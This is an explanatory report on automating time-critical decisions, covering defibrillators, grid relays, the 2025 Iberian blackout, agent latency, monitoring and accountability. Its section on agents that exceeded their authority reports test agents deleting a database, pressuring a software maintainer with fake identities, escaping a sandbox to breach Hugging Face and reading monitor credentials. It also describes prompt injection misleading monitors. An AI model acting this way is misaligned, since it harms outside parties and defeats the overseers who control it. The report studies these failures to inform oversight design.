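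Better sensing can make the choice of trigger less important. *Relation between detection rate and inappropriate shocks in single versus dual chamber* compared single-chamber devices, which sense one chamber of the heart, with dual-chamber devices, which also sense an upper chamber. Counting only shocks at 200 beats a minute or more, instead of 170 or more, significantly reduced the share of single-chamber patients with inappropriate shocks but made no difference for dual-chamber patients. The researchers did this analysis after the trial ended, so it is weaker evidence than MADIT-RIT.

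One proposal would let patients confirm treatment on a phone app. This could work for slower rhythms, when the patient is awake and can wait. The device would still have to treat anyone who didn't answer, because they might be unconscious.

### Protective relays

Protection on a power grid has to act even faster than a defibrillator. A short circuit may raise the current in a line to ten times its normal level. Heating rises with the square of the current, so the line heats 100 times as fast. Nearby generators can't deliver their power during the fault, so they speed up and may fall out of step with the rest of the grid within a few tenths of a second. Protective relays therefore detect the fault and open circuit breakers, typically within about 0.1 s.

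North American grid organisations publish how often relays misoperate, as a share of all protection system operations, as ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) explains. In the last quarter of 2025, WECC, which oversees reliability in western North America, counted 53 misoperations among 1,223 operations, or 4.3%. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* reports a rate of nearly 6% for the central region in 2024, the lowest in six years.

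So about 95% of relay operations are correct, compared with 9% in the braking example. Short circuits are common enough on a large network, and the surge in current distinctive enough, that real alarms outnumber false ones. Unnecessary disconnections are still by far the most common kind of misoperation, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS*.

Engineers can reduce both errors by combining relays. Suppose that relays fail independently, and that each one misses 1% of faults and trips falsely in 0.1% of harmless disturbances.

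| Arrangement | Missed faults | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | 1% | 0.1% |
| Either of two can trip | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Both of two must agree | 2% | 0.0001% |
| Two of three must agree | 0.03% | 0.0003% |

Using two relays makes one error, either wrong action or failure to act, less likely but makes the other more likely. Using three relays and acting only when at least two call for it reduces both errors. The benefit shrinks if all three have the same wrong setting, because they will make the same mistake.

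The harm from a false trip also depends on the state of the grid. When the grid is not under stress, power usually takes another route and customers notice nothing. When other lines are already down, the same error can spread the failure. Oak Ridge notes that misoperations have made most cascading outages worse.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, generators across Spain disconnected as protection against high voltage, and within half a minute mainland Spain and Portugal had lost power. In a report published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, a 49-member expert panel called it the most severe blackout in Europe in more than 20 years, and the first caused by excessive voltage. Specialists from two grid operators that the blackout hadn't affected led the panel.

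The times below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), except the last, which Digital Substation reports.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the European grid |
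| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete |

The feedback involved reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Too much of it raises the voltage. Many of the generators had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose when they disconnected. The disconnections also left some lines lightly loaded, which raised the voltage further. It then reached the level at which more generators were set to disconnect automatically, or trip. Such a cascade continues as long as each disconnection raises the voltage enough to trip the next generator. Trading firms created a similar feedback in 2010, when each protected itself by leaving the market.

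A generator that disconnects at a dangerous voltage is doing what its owner intended. But such correct decisions explain only part of the Iberian disaster, because the panel found that many protection settings diverged from the requirements or didn't suit the needs of the grid. Spain also allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV network, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. For a generator set to disconnect at 440 kV, Spain's limit leaves a margin of only 5 kV, while Portugal's leaves 20 kV.

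People could not have stopped the cascade once it began. Spain had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but operators had to connect them by hand. Only about 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32, partly because operators had disconnected some reactors earlier, when the voltage was low. The loss of generation in Granada and the separation from the European grid were 22 s apart. Assuming an operator needs three minutes to choose and connect a reactor, the deadline ratio was about 0.1.

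Spain and Portugal also had systems that automatically cut off customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. These worked as intended but couldn't correct excessive voltage, and cutting demand tends to unload the lines even more. The panel recommends better settings for disconnection, generators that respond to voltage automatically, and defence plans that account for rapid voltage changes. All of these are narrow automation, and the panel considers them technically feasible already.

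### Who chooses the costs and who bears them

The activation rule gives a sensible answer only if *F* and *M* include the harm to everyone. Suppose disconnecting a power plant unnecessarily costs its owner $10,000 in lost sales, and staying connected during a dangerous surge costs $5 million in repairs. The owner would disconnect at any probability of danger above 0.2%. Now suppose each disconnection also costs other people *E*, whether or not the plant was in danger. The threshold becomes

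*p* > (*F* + *E*) / (*F* + *M*)

If *E* is $1 million, the threshold rises to about 20%. An owner that counts only its own losses will disconnect far too readily, so someone responsible for the whole grid has to set the limits. The panel's report leaves the question of liability for the blackout to the national authorities.

With heart devices, the patient suffers the harm from either error, and the doctor has little reason to favour one over the other. The choice can still be difficult because some patients may fear a painful shock more than a brief faint, and a standard setting doesn't account for that.

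Missed activations of emergency braking harm pedestrians most, while false ones harm the people in the car and behind it. NHTSA decides how strict the tests are, but manufacturers have to recall cars that brake dangerously without cause, even if the fault arose from trying to pass the tests. The Alliance calls this unfair. NHTSA answers that it can't list every false-braking scenario in advance and that recalls let it judge each case on its facts. This arrangement gives manufacturers a strong reason to build better sensors, but it also lets the regulator demand earlier braking without bearing the consequences of the mistakes that follow.

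### Could an adaptive agent do better?

A system that judged the probability of danger from the whole scene could outperform a single fixed trigger. It might brake sooner near a school, or when a ball rolls into the road. But this doesn't require an autonomous agent, because a neural network can estimate the danger while braking remains the only permitted action. A fixed rule can also allow for urgency. In the delayed group of MADIT-RIT, devices waited a minute at moderately fast heart rates but only 2.5 s at the most dangerous ones.

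Learning on the job is harder because real dangers are rare and acting makes it hard to tell whether action was needed. After a car has braked, nobody can be sure that it would otherwise have crashed. In the registry of cautiously programmed defibrillators, 3.5% of patients a year needed treatment, so an average device would operate for almost 29 years before its first real case. People notice false activations more than near misses, so an agent that learned from complaints would probably learn to act too rarely.

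Pooling data from thousands of devices solves part of the problem, but changing their settings is not urgent, so people have months to examine the evidence, run a trial and approve a new trigger. People also have to decide how many rear-end collisions are worth accepting to save one pedestrian, because crash data can't determine that.

Agents that each protect one machine could make a grid less stable. The last power plant still connected during a surge faces the highest voltage, so an agent trained only on damage to its own plant would learn to disconnect before its neighbours. Coordinating the plants' disconnection settings avoids this.

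A drawback of fixed triggers is that a wrong setting remains until somebody changes it. After the trials, many patients still had defibrillators programmed under the old assumptions. Software could search clinic records for those devices, and a doctor could reprogram them at the patient's next check-up.

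## Do AI agents stay within their limits?

Unlike a relay or a defibrillator, an agent built on a large language model can write commands for other software. Before giving it a fast task, the owner needs to know whether it can meet the deadline and whether it will take only permitted actions.

### How long agents take to respond

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Epoch AI, a research group, measured the time from sending a request to receiving the first token of the reply. It told each model to answer with one word and switched off reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before answering. With 50,000 tokens of input, about as long as a short novel, curves fitted to the measurements gave times from 0.9 s for GPT-5.6 Terra to 2.8 s for Claude Opus 5. With 850,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol took about 15 s. Extending the curves down to no input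 gives 0.5–1.8 s, but this is a rough guess because the tests didn't include short prompts. The times include the trip across the internet and any queue at the provider, so a model running on its owner's computers might respond sooner.

The remaining tokens follow one at a time, because each depends on those before it. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Sonnet 5* gives output speeds of 54 tokens a second for Astra and 79 for Sonnet 5, or about 19 ms and 13 ms per token. A controller that must issue a command every millisecond would fall at least a dozen commands behind while the model wrote one token. A 30-token command takes roughly half a second to write, and 1,000 tokens of reasoning take 13–19 seconds.

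Large models can be too slow for some control loops in mobile networks. According to *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026), these loops run every 10 ms to 1 s, while a large model on a single high-end processor takes 200 ms to several seconds per query.

An agent would miss the deadlines estimated at the start for the electronic trade, the short circuit and probably the pedestrian. It could meet the 30 s deadline for missile defence or the ten-minute deadline for a network intrusion if it needed few enough steps. An agent that takes 19 s per command can run one command in 30 s and about 30 in ten minutes. Language-model agents are therefore mainly an alternative to preset rules when the deadline is between a few seconds and several minutes, which is long enough for the agent but often too short for careful human review.

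A model that makes better decisions can still perform worse if it responds too late. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six types of video game, including Mario and Tetris. One of them, Jev, is a decision model, which rates a list of permitted actions instead of writing out an answer. GPT-6.1 Sol, a slower model, beat Jev in five of the six types when the game paused for each decision. When the game kept running, GPT-6.1 Sol's average score fell far below Jev's.

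| Model | Type | Average response time | Score out of 100, game running |
|---|---|---|---|
| JevK5 4B | Decision | 0.25 s | 7.42 |
| Jev | Decision | 0.52 s | 13.51 |
| StartLux 27B | Decision | 0.82 s | 16.62 |
| MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed | Language | 1.60 s | 5.95 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | Language | 7.72 s | 2.44 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Language | 18.97 s | 1.51 |

Speed isn't enough either, since the quickest model in the table scored less than half as much as StartLux, which took three times as long. None of the models played well, and the results depend on how fast each game runs, which the researchers chose. But *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025), an earlier study, found much the same pattern. Counting thinking time as delay lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's performance more than three times as much as the older GPT-3.5's, and hardly affected simple agents that follow a fixed set of states and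 responses.

### Slow models that adjust fast controllers

Engineers can still use a language model in a fast system if it doesn't have to make the fast decisions. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys designs in which a simple controller acts within milliseconds and the model changes the controller's settings every few seconds or minutes. If the model fails to answer, the controller keeps using the last settings it received.

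Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein (2025), in *Symbiotic Agents*, built such a system for a 5G test network. The controller gives each group of users a share of the network's capacity, and corrects it in a loop of 10 ms or less:

new capacity = current capacity + *K* × (target data rate − actual data rate)

The setting *K* determines how strongly the controller reacts. The language model periodically checks how many corrections the controller needed to reach its target, and changes *K* if the average is above two. When the radio signal got worse, the model raised *K* from 0.3 to 1.5 in three steps. A small language model could do its part in 82 ms. The combined system made about a fifth as many decision errors as a language model working alone, although the designers ran this test themselves.

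A bad setting could make the error grow with each correction. Suppose each unit of capacity adds *g* units to the data rate. Each correction then multiplies the remaining error by 1 − *gK*. If *g* is 0.5, a *K* of 0.3 leaves 85% of the error after each correction, and a *K* of 1.5 leaves 25%. But a *K* of 4.5 multiplies the error by −1.25, so the data rate overshoots the target by more each time. After 20 corrections, or 0.2 s, the error would be almost 90 times as large, unless the capacity reached its maximum or minimum first. The model couldn't correct its mistake that quickly, so something outside it has to reject any *K* above a safe maximum, which in this example is 4.

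Du and Chan make the same point more generally. If a setting is wrong by at most *δ*, and the controller's command changes by at most *L* for each unit of change in the setting, the command is wrong by at most *L* × *δ*. A controller that can tolerate a disturbance of that size will stay near its target. Du and Chan call this a design template, not a theorem, and say the field's main open problem is the lack of formal stability proofs. The argument also requires a limit on *δ*. A language model's settings can be far off, so in practice the limit has to come from a separate check on them.

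Other designs take the model out of the fast loop. In *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026), the model writes one configuration for each request and a deterministic controller does the work. *Program Distillation* (2026) describes converting a model's skill into a program that runs without the model, and reports better decisions and shorter delays. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol study Jev's failures between games and write instructions for Jev. They adopted new instructions only if Jev's score improved on separate practice tasks. After two rounds, Jev's average score on the final test rose from 13.51 to 24.19.

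These designs use the language model well before the deadline, when people also have time to act. An engineer can test a program or a set of instructions before letting it control anything. For deadlines under a second, recent research mostly supports narrow automation that a language model has helped to design or adjust.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

When the deadline is longer, an agent can take the actions itself, and its owner has to rely on it to stay within its authority. In July 2025, the Replit agent deleted a production database, and a snapshot was used to reverse the deletion. Ghanem concludes from this incident that reversibility mattered more than the agent's instructions.

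A year later, AI agents that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise using seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 such actions. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm.

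Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 1 of its 35 runs. These shares are a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in general. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests and actions, and had given the agents open internet access. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to finish within its scope. The runs also weren't fully independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

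The behaviour began on 25 July, but the alert didn't come until 28 July. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, which came from general security monitoring because there was no live monitoring of the evaluation itself. The software maintainer's check worked better because the agent's proposed code had no effect until a person accepted it.

The intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, took much longer to contain. OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks when the agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. The first date below comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the date of Hugging Face's disclosure comes from its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and the rest come from OpenAI's technical report.

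| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity. OpenAI staff investigate and let the evaluation continue |
| 8 July | Agents begin to reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, which it detected itself |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
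| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face and takes its first containment measures |

OpenAI took eight days from the start of the compromise to detect the activity that led it to the cause, and nine to begin containing the compromise. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The agents averaged one action every 22 s, too fast for anyone to review each one properly. But staff had two weeks between the June alert and the compromise to decide whether to continue the testing. Stopping that evaluation might not have prevented the later intrusion, since the agents found more than one way out, but OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

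The agents in this test also ran without any of the cyber protections, standing instructions or automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products. An internal research prototype, which OpenAI didn't intend to release, did most of the damage. According to Axios, the agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A monitor isn't a dependable hard limit if the agent can gain access to it.

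In both incidents, the agents exceeded their limits while trying to complete an assigned task, and an agent with an urgent real task would have a similar goal. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for succeeding by unintended methods. But neither incident shows how often an agent with its normal safeguards would exceed its authority.

In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, and that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had planned to sell this model, unlike the research prototype, so the problem isn't confined to experimental systems.

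### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

AISI now plans to monitor its evaluations as they run, so that it can block out-of-scope actions. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* calls this real-time failure detection, in which software monitors the agent's behaviour, flags anything unusual, and stops the agent or calls a person. The report, from a non-profit whose members include AI companies and research institutes, recommends separate checks before an action, during it and across a series of actions, because no single check catches every failure.

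A check can prevent an action only if the action waits for it. If an agent takes *n* steps of *a* seconds each, and the monitor needs *c* seconds to check a step, then

total time = *n* × (*a* + *c*)

An agent that takes ten steps of 2 s each finishes in 20 s. If a second language model takes 1.5 s to check each step, the total rises to 35 s, which would miss a 30-second deadline. If the owner has it check only the two irreversible steps, the total is 23 s. Checking a preset rule, such as a list of permitted recipients, adds only milliseconds.

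Reviewing actions afterwards doesn't slow the agent, but it can only prevent later actions and repair reversible damage. At the average rate of the Hugging Face intrusion, an agent would take about 27 more actions during a ten-minute review. The messages AISI's agents sent to real people had already gone out by the time anyone saw them.

Partnership on AI proposes matching the amount of checking an agent gets to how serious a mistake would be, whether people could reverse it, and what tools and memory the agent has. Payments, deletions and messages need the most checking, and work in an isolated test environment needs less. It also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly adjusted monitor may overwhelm people with alerts.

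An email or web page can contain hidden instructions that lead an agent to misuse its authority, an attack known as prompt injection. If the monitor is a language model that reads the same email, the instructions may mislead it too. Surapani and colleagues would therefore check where an instruction came from, as well as whether the agent has permission for the action. For example, the agent might be allowed to use information from a stranger's email in a reply, but not to make a payment because the email asked for one.

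### Measuring shared blind spots

Misleading text is only one reason why an agent and its monitor might fail together. Ghanem proposes a way to measure how often they do:

coincident-failure ratio = observed rate of escaping errors ÷ (agent's error rate × monitor's miss rate)

Suppose an agent errs in 1% of its actions and the monitor misses 10% of errors in general. If the two fail independently, the monitor will miss an error in 0.1% of actions. If the observed figure is 0.3%, the ratio of observed to expected misses is 3, and the monitor is missing 30% of this agent's errors. The monitor is still useful, because without it 1% of actions would contain an uncorrected error. But an owner who assumed independence would expect 10 missed errors in 10,000 actions when there would actually be 30.

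The ratio equals 1 plus the covariance divided by the product of the two average failure rates, which is another form of the covariance formula from the case for autonomous agents. In this example it is 1 + 0.2%/0.1% = 3. It can't exceed 10 here, because at 10 the monitor would miss every error the agent makes.

To measure it, testers need known errors, some from the agent and some from an independent source, so that they can compare the monitor's miss rates on the two. A hundred of the agent's errors would give only a rough estimate. If the monitor missed 30 of them, its true miss rate on the agent's errors could plausibly be from 21% to 39%, which puts the ratio of the two miss rates between about 2 and 4. Ghanem would measure each type of error separately and repeat the test whenever the agent's or the monitor's model changes.

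Measurements in other tasks suggest that a ratio of 3 is quite possible. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested how well language models understand their teammates in games such as Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Some cases were hard for every model, which alone would make joint errors 3.8 to 11.2 times as common as if the models erred independently. Copies of Opus 5.5 failed together 1.66 times as often as this shared difficulty predicted. Using different models removed that extra factor, but not the effect of the hard cases.

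*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. If *n* answers have correlation *r*, then

equivalent number of independent answers = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Thirty answers with that correlation are equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones, and no number of extra answers could raise this above 1.7. Some of the correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key, and estimating quantities differs from monitoring an agent. Even so, a company would probably gain little from adding a tenth similar monitor.

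Evidence is mixed on whether buying from another supplier reduces shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. The study of small models found no clear difference between models of the same family and others. Having different suppliers is therefore only weak evidence that two models make independent errors, and the owner has to test the particular pair.

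A faster monitor isn't necessarily more independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with faster, cheaper decision models at grading work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. So a decision model might check an agent's action in half a second and still miss the same mistakes as a slower monitor.

### The reply from supporters of delegation

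Supporters of autonomous agents can fairly object that the worst incidents happened with safeguards switched off. OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have recognised the Hugging Face intrusion as unsafe, though the company is assessing its own system. In AISI's test, agents stayed within scope in 112 of 122 runs despite open internet access. Supporters also expect better models to make fewer mistakes.

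Better agents may well make fewer mistakes, but escaping errors don't fall in the same proportion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models share more of their errors. Suppose a new model halves the agent's error rate to 0.5%, while the ratio rises from 3 to 5. The share of actions with an escaping error falls only from 0.3% to 0.25%. If the ratio rises to 7, the share rises to 0.35%, and the better agent is less safe in this respect. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise finds that higher accuracy doesn't necessarily make the errors of AI judges more independent.

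Using varied monitors helps. Ghanem cites an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment, by Nogueira and colleagues, voting among five versions gave less than half the improvement it would have given if the versions had failed independently. Checks that don't use a language model avoid its blind spots, but each covers only the faults its designers anticipated.

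The strongest reply is that waiting also does harm. Hugging Face says it detected and analysed July's intrusion largely with its own AI, so agents can help to contain the damage that other agents cause. Let *g* be the average benefit of letting an agent act at once instead of using a preset rule, *q* the chance that it exceeds its authority in a given case, and *H* the average harm when it does. Delegation is worthwhile when

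*g* > *q* × *H*

If acting at once saves an average of $5,000 and the agent exceeds its authority in one case in 1,000 (*q*), delegation is worthwhile as long as the average harm in those cases (*H*) is below $5 million. The recent incidents can't be used to estimate *q* because they took place under unusual conditions. *H* is even harder to estimate for an agent with open internet access, since one rare case could cause more harm than thousands of ordinary ones. Restricting what the agent can reach limits *H* and makes the comparison more reliable.

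## Who answers for the decision?

Automating an urgent decision can be worthwhile on average and still do serious harm in a rare case. Someone then has to explain the harm, pay for it and prevent a repeat. The bank knows whom to ask when a clerk approves a bad payment, but when a machine acts within two seconds, each person involved can blame someone else. The operator had no time to intervene, the maker didn't choose where the machine would work, and the owner never saw the case.

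### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between courses of action. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the maker to the user. If a candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is to blame, because everybody knows what candles do, but the maker is to blame if the candle explodes.

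A machine that learns while it works upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to a building's traffic and makes an executive wait on the 34th floor for half an hour and miss an important meeting. The maker couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings. Such systems learn by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using these machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility, where nobody can justly be blamed.

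Speed is one reason he gives for people losing control, since nobody can supervise in real time a computer that runs 16 lifts or a nuclear plant. But speed creates a responsibility gap only when the machine is also too unpredictable to authorise in advance. A protective relay acts far too fast for supervision, yet whoever chose its setting knew what it would do. Autonomous agents fit both conditions much better than narrow automation does.

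In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and considers whether to blame its programmers, the commander who sent it, or the machine itself. The programmers may have warned buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and they can't control what it learns later, any more than parents can control their grown-up children. The commander took a risk by sending it, like an officer who fires long-range artillery, but this comparison becomes less fair as the weapon chooses more of its own targets. Nobody can punish the machine, because punishment requires something that can suffer. Sparrow believes a just war requires someone to answer for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

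He also expected the competition for speed to push armies to drop human approval. Keeping it wouldn't fully settle who is responsible, because a pilot who fires at what a computer has labelled an enemy is relying on a judgement the pilot can't check. But his argument applies only to weapons that really choose for themselves, and he accepted that the weapons of his own time were more like artillery.

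### The people who chose to use the machine

The main reply is that people answer for the risks they take, even if they can't predict the particular outcome. An artillery officer knows that some shells will miss without knowing where each one will land. Matthias dismisses statistical assurances, such as 97% of lifts performing close to their best, because they don't rule out an error. But they don't need to, because an owner who knows the error rate and the worst possible loss can decide whether to run the machine, and can fairly be held responsible for that decision.

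*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* contends that Sparrow's argument rests on an incoherent assumption and that autonomous weapons aren't wrong in principle. In support, one could argue that either people make all the decisions, or the machine really makes some and it's hard to see why it isn't responsible for those. Sparrow's answer is the child soldier, who makes real choices but is too young to answer for them. Most people would still blame the commander who gave the child a gun, though Sparrow would object that the commander didn't control what the child did with it.

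Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must answer for every action in war. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for what the robots do. This ensures that there is an identified person to hold responsible, but agreeing to take the blame doesn't make that person deserve it, and they may have little idea what the robots could do.

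An owner's promise to answer for an agent's mistakes is more reasonable when the agent has a hard limit, because the owner then knows roughly how large a mistake to expect.

### Meaningful human control

If responsibility can rest on decisions made beforehand, those decisions need to give people some real control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for such control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to people's relevant moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them, including in situations other than the present one. The second, tracing, requires that the system's results be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using it.

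Neither condition requires anyone to approve an action as it happens. A person's presence is not enough either, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has little control.

To explain tracking, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that correctly distinguished wolves from huskies in its test photographs, but only by detecting snow in the background. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. Security software that detects theft by the volume of data leaving a server can make the same kind of mistake and treat a large backup as theft.

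One example of tracing is a drunk driver, who may be incapable of driving responsibly at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, a pilot may be unable to question a collision-avoidance system in a split second, but should check beforehand that it will allow a safe flight. The pilot can't inspect everything and has to trust engineers and mechanics, so responsibility may trace back to them instead. Designers must also enable users to make these checks.

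Meeting one condition can make the other harder to meet. A fixed rule is easy to trace to its author, but it can't respond to a reason the author left out. An agent might notice that a ward is relying on a server and leave it connected, which is better tracking, but perhaps nobody understood beforehand what the agent would do. Both conditions are necessary, so the agent's good judgement doesn't make up for an owner who didn't know how it would behave.

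### Operators who take the blame

After an accident, people tend to hold whoever was nearest the controls responsible. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares these operators to the part of a car that crumples to protect the passengers. In her cases, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

During the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Misleading readings suggested there was too much water, so the operators shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, in a front-page headline, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error. But the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

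Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he needed to lower it. The aircraft hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze. Airbus had begun replacing that type of sensor, but this aircraft still had the old ones. Elish also criticises the certification rules, which count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so only the pilot can be at fault when the handover fails.

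Elish doesn't claim that these operators made no mistakes, and a few well-known cases can't show how often operators are blamed unfairly. The Air France pilots had time to recover, so their main problems were confusing information and lack of practice. Blaming the person at the controls would be even harder to justify if they had only one second to respond.

Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the fault, and months of inquiries had blamed the manufacturer before the story became public. In Tempe, video of the operator came out within days, and prosecutors charged only her. Evidence about the system needs to be available before the public settles on a culprit.

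### What each role can answer for

Ghanem argues that people often confuse three jobs when they talk about "human oversight". An operator performs or approves individual actions. A supervisor watches the running system, adjusts its limits within an agreed policy, audits a sample of its actions and can halt it. The accountable owner decides which actions the machine may take at speed, accepts the remaining risk and answers for the results. The owner should be independent of the team that builds or runs the machine.

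With a deadline ratio below 1, a fair division of responsibility would look roughly like this:

| Role | Can fairly answer for | Can't fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Reporting faults noticed earlier and restoring the system properly | Failing to stop the first action |
| Supervisor | How quickly the machine stopped after an alarm, and whether the audits took place | The first action, if it was within the approved limits |
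| Accountable owner | The choice to use the machine, its limits, and enough staff to supervise it | Creating a hidden defect in software the organisation bought |

Someone can be answerable for an outcome without being to blame for it. If a hidden defect causes the harm, the owner still has to explain what happened and put it right, while the maker may deserve the blame.

For slower tasks, an operator can answer for an approval only if they actually checked the proposal. Ghanem suggests comparing how often operators overrule a machine with how often it is wrong. If 2% of its proposals are wrong, a careful operator should reject about 10 in 500. One who has approved all 500 almost certainly isn't checking, because the chance that every proposal was right is about 1 in 24,000. The fault may still lie with the manager who gave that operator 500 proposals to approve in a day. Ghanem also recommends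 testing supervisors by timing them in regular halt drills.

### A hospital server goes offline

Suppose a hospital moves its nightly backup to a new storage company. The hospital's security software wrongly flags the transfer as theft and disconnects the patient-records server within two seconds. Staff need 40 minutes to restore it. The outage costs the hospital €50,000 and delays one patient's treatment, causing €200,000 of harm.

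There was reason for the software to act before an engineer reviewed the evidence. The review would take 30 minutes, and a thief could copy the whole database in ten, so the deadline ratio was 10/30, or 0.33. Who answers for the software's decision depends on which of the three positions the hospital had taken.

| Question | Autonomous agent | Narrow automation | Slowed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided what? | The security chief gave the agent a goal and access to the server. The agent chose to disconnect it | The security chief approved the rule and its threshold. The software applied them | The security chief approved a speed limit on suspicious transfers. An engineer decides whether to disconnect |
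| What record exists? | What the agent read, the commands it sent and any explanation it wrote | The rule, its author, the restoration test and the reading that triggered it | The same, plus the engineer's evidence and reasons |
| Who pays first? | The hospital and the patient | The hospital and the patient | The hospital, for a late backup |
| What changes? | The agent's access, its instructions or the model | The rule exempts the new storage company | The engineer gets a list of scheduled backups |

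In the third column, the software takes two seconds to cut the transfer to a thirtieth of its normal speed. Copying the database would now take five hours, which raises the deadline ratio to 10, and the wards can use the records throughout. If the engineer still disconnects the server by mistake, it's fair to ask why, because there was time to check. If the software disconnects the server, whoever built or configured the block that should have prevented it has to answer for it.

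The agent leaves the weakest record. It may write a sensible explanation, but a language model's account of its own action isn't reliable evidence of what caused the action. The repair is also less certain. The hospital can test a corrected rule on last month's traffic and see exactly what it would have done, whereas new instructions only make the agent less likely to repeat the mistake, and it may respond differently to a slightly different case. After such an incident, many hospitals would forbid the agent to disconnect that server, which moves them towards narrow automation.

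### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 applies most of its duties to high-risk uses, such as AI safety components in the electricity supply. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, override it and stop it safely. Apart from some uses of biometric identification, the article doesn't require people to confirm each result. A system that acts within milliseconds can therefore comply, even though nobody can press a stop button in time to prevent its first action.

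Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the system seems dangerous, deployers must suspend its use and inform the maker. They must also keep the logs they control for at least six months.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

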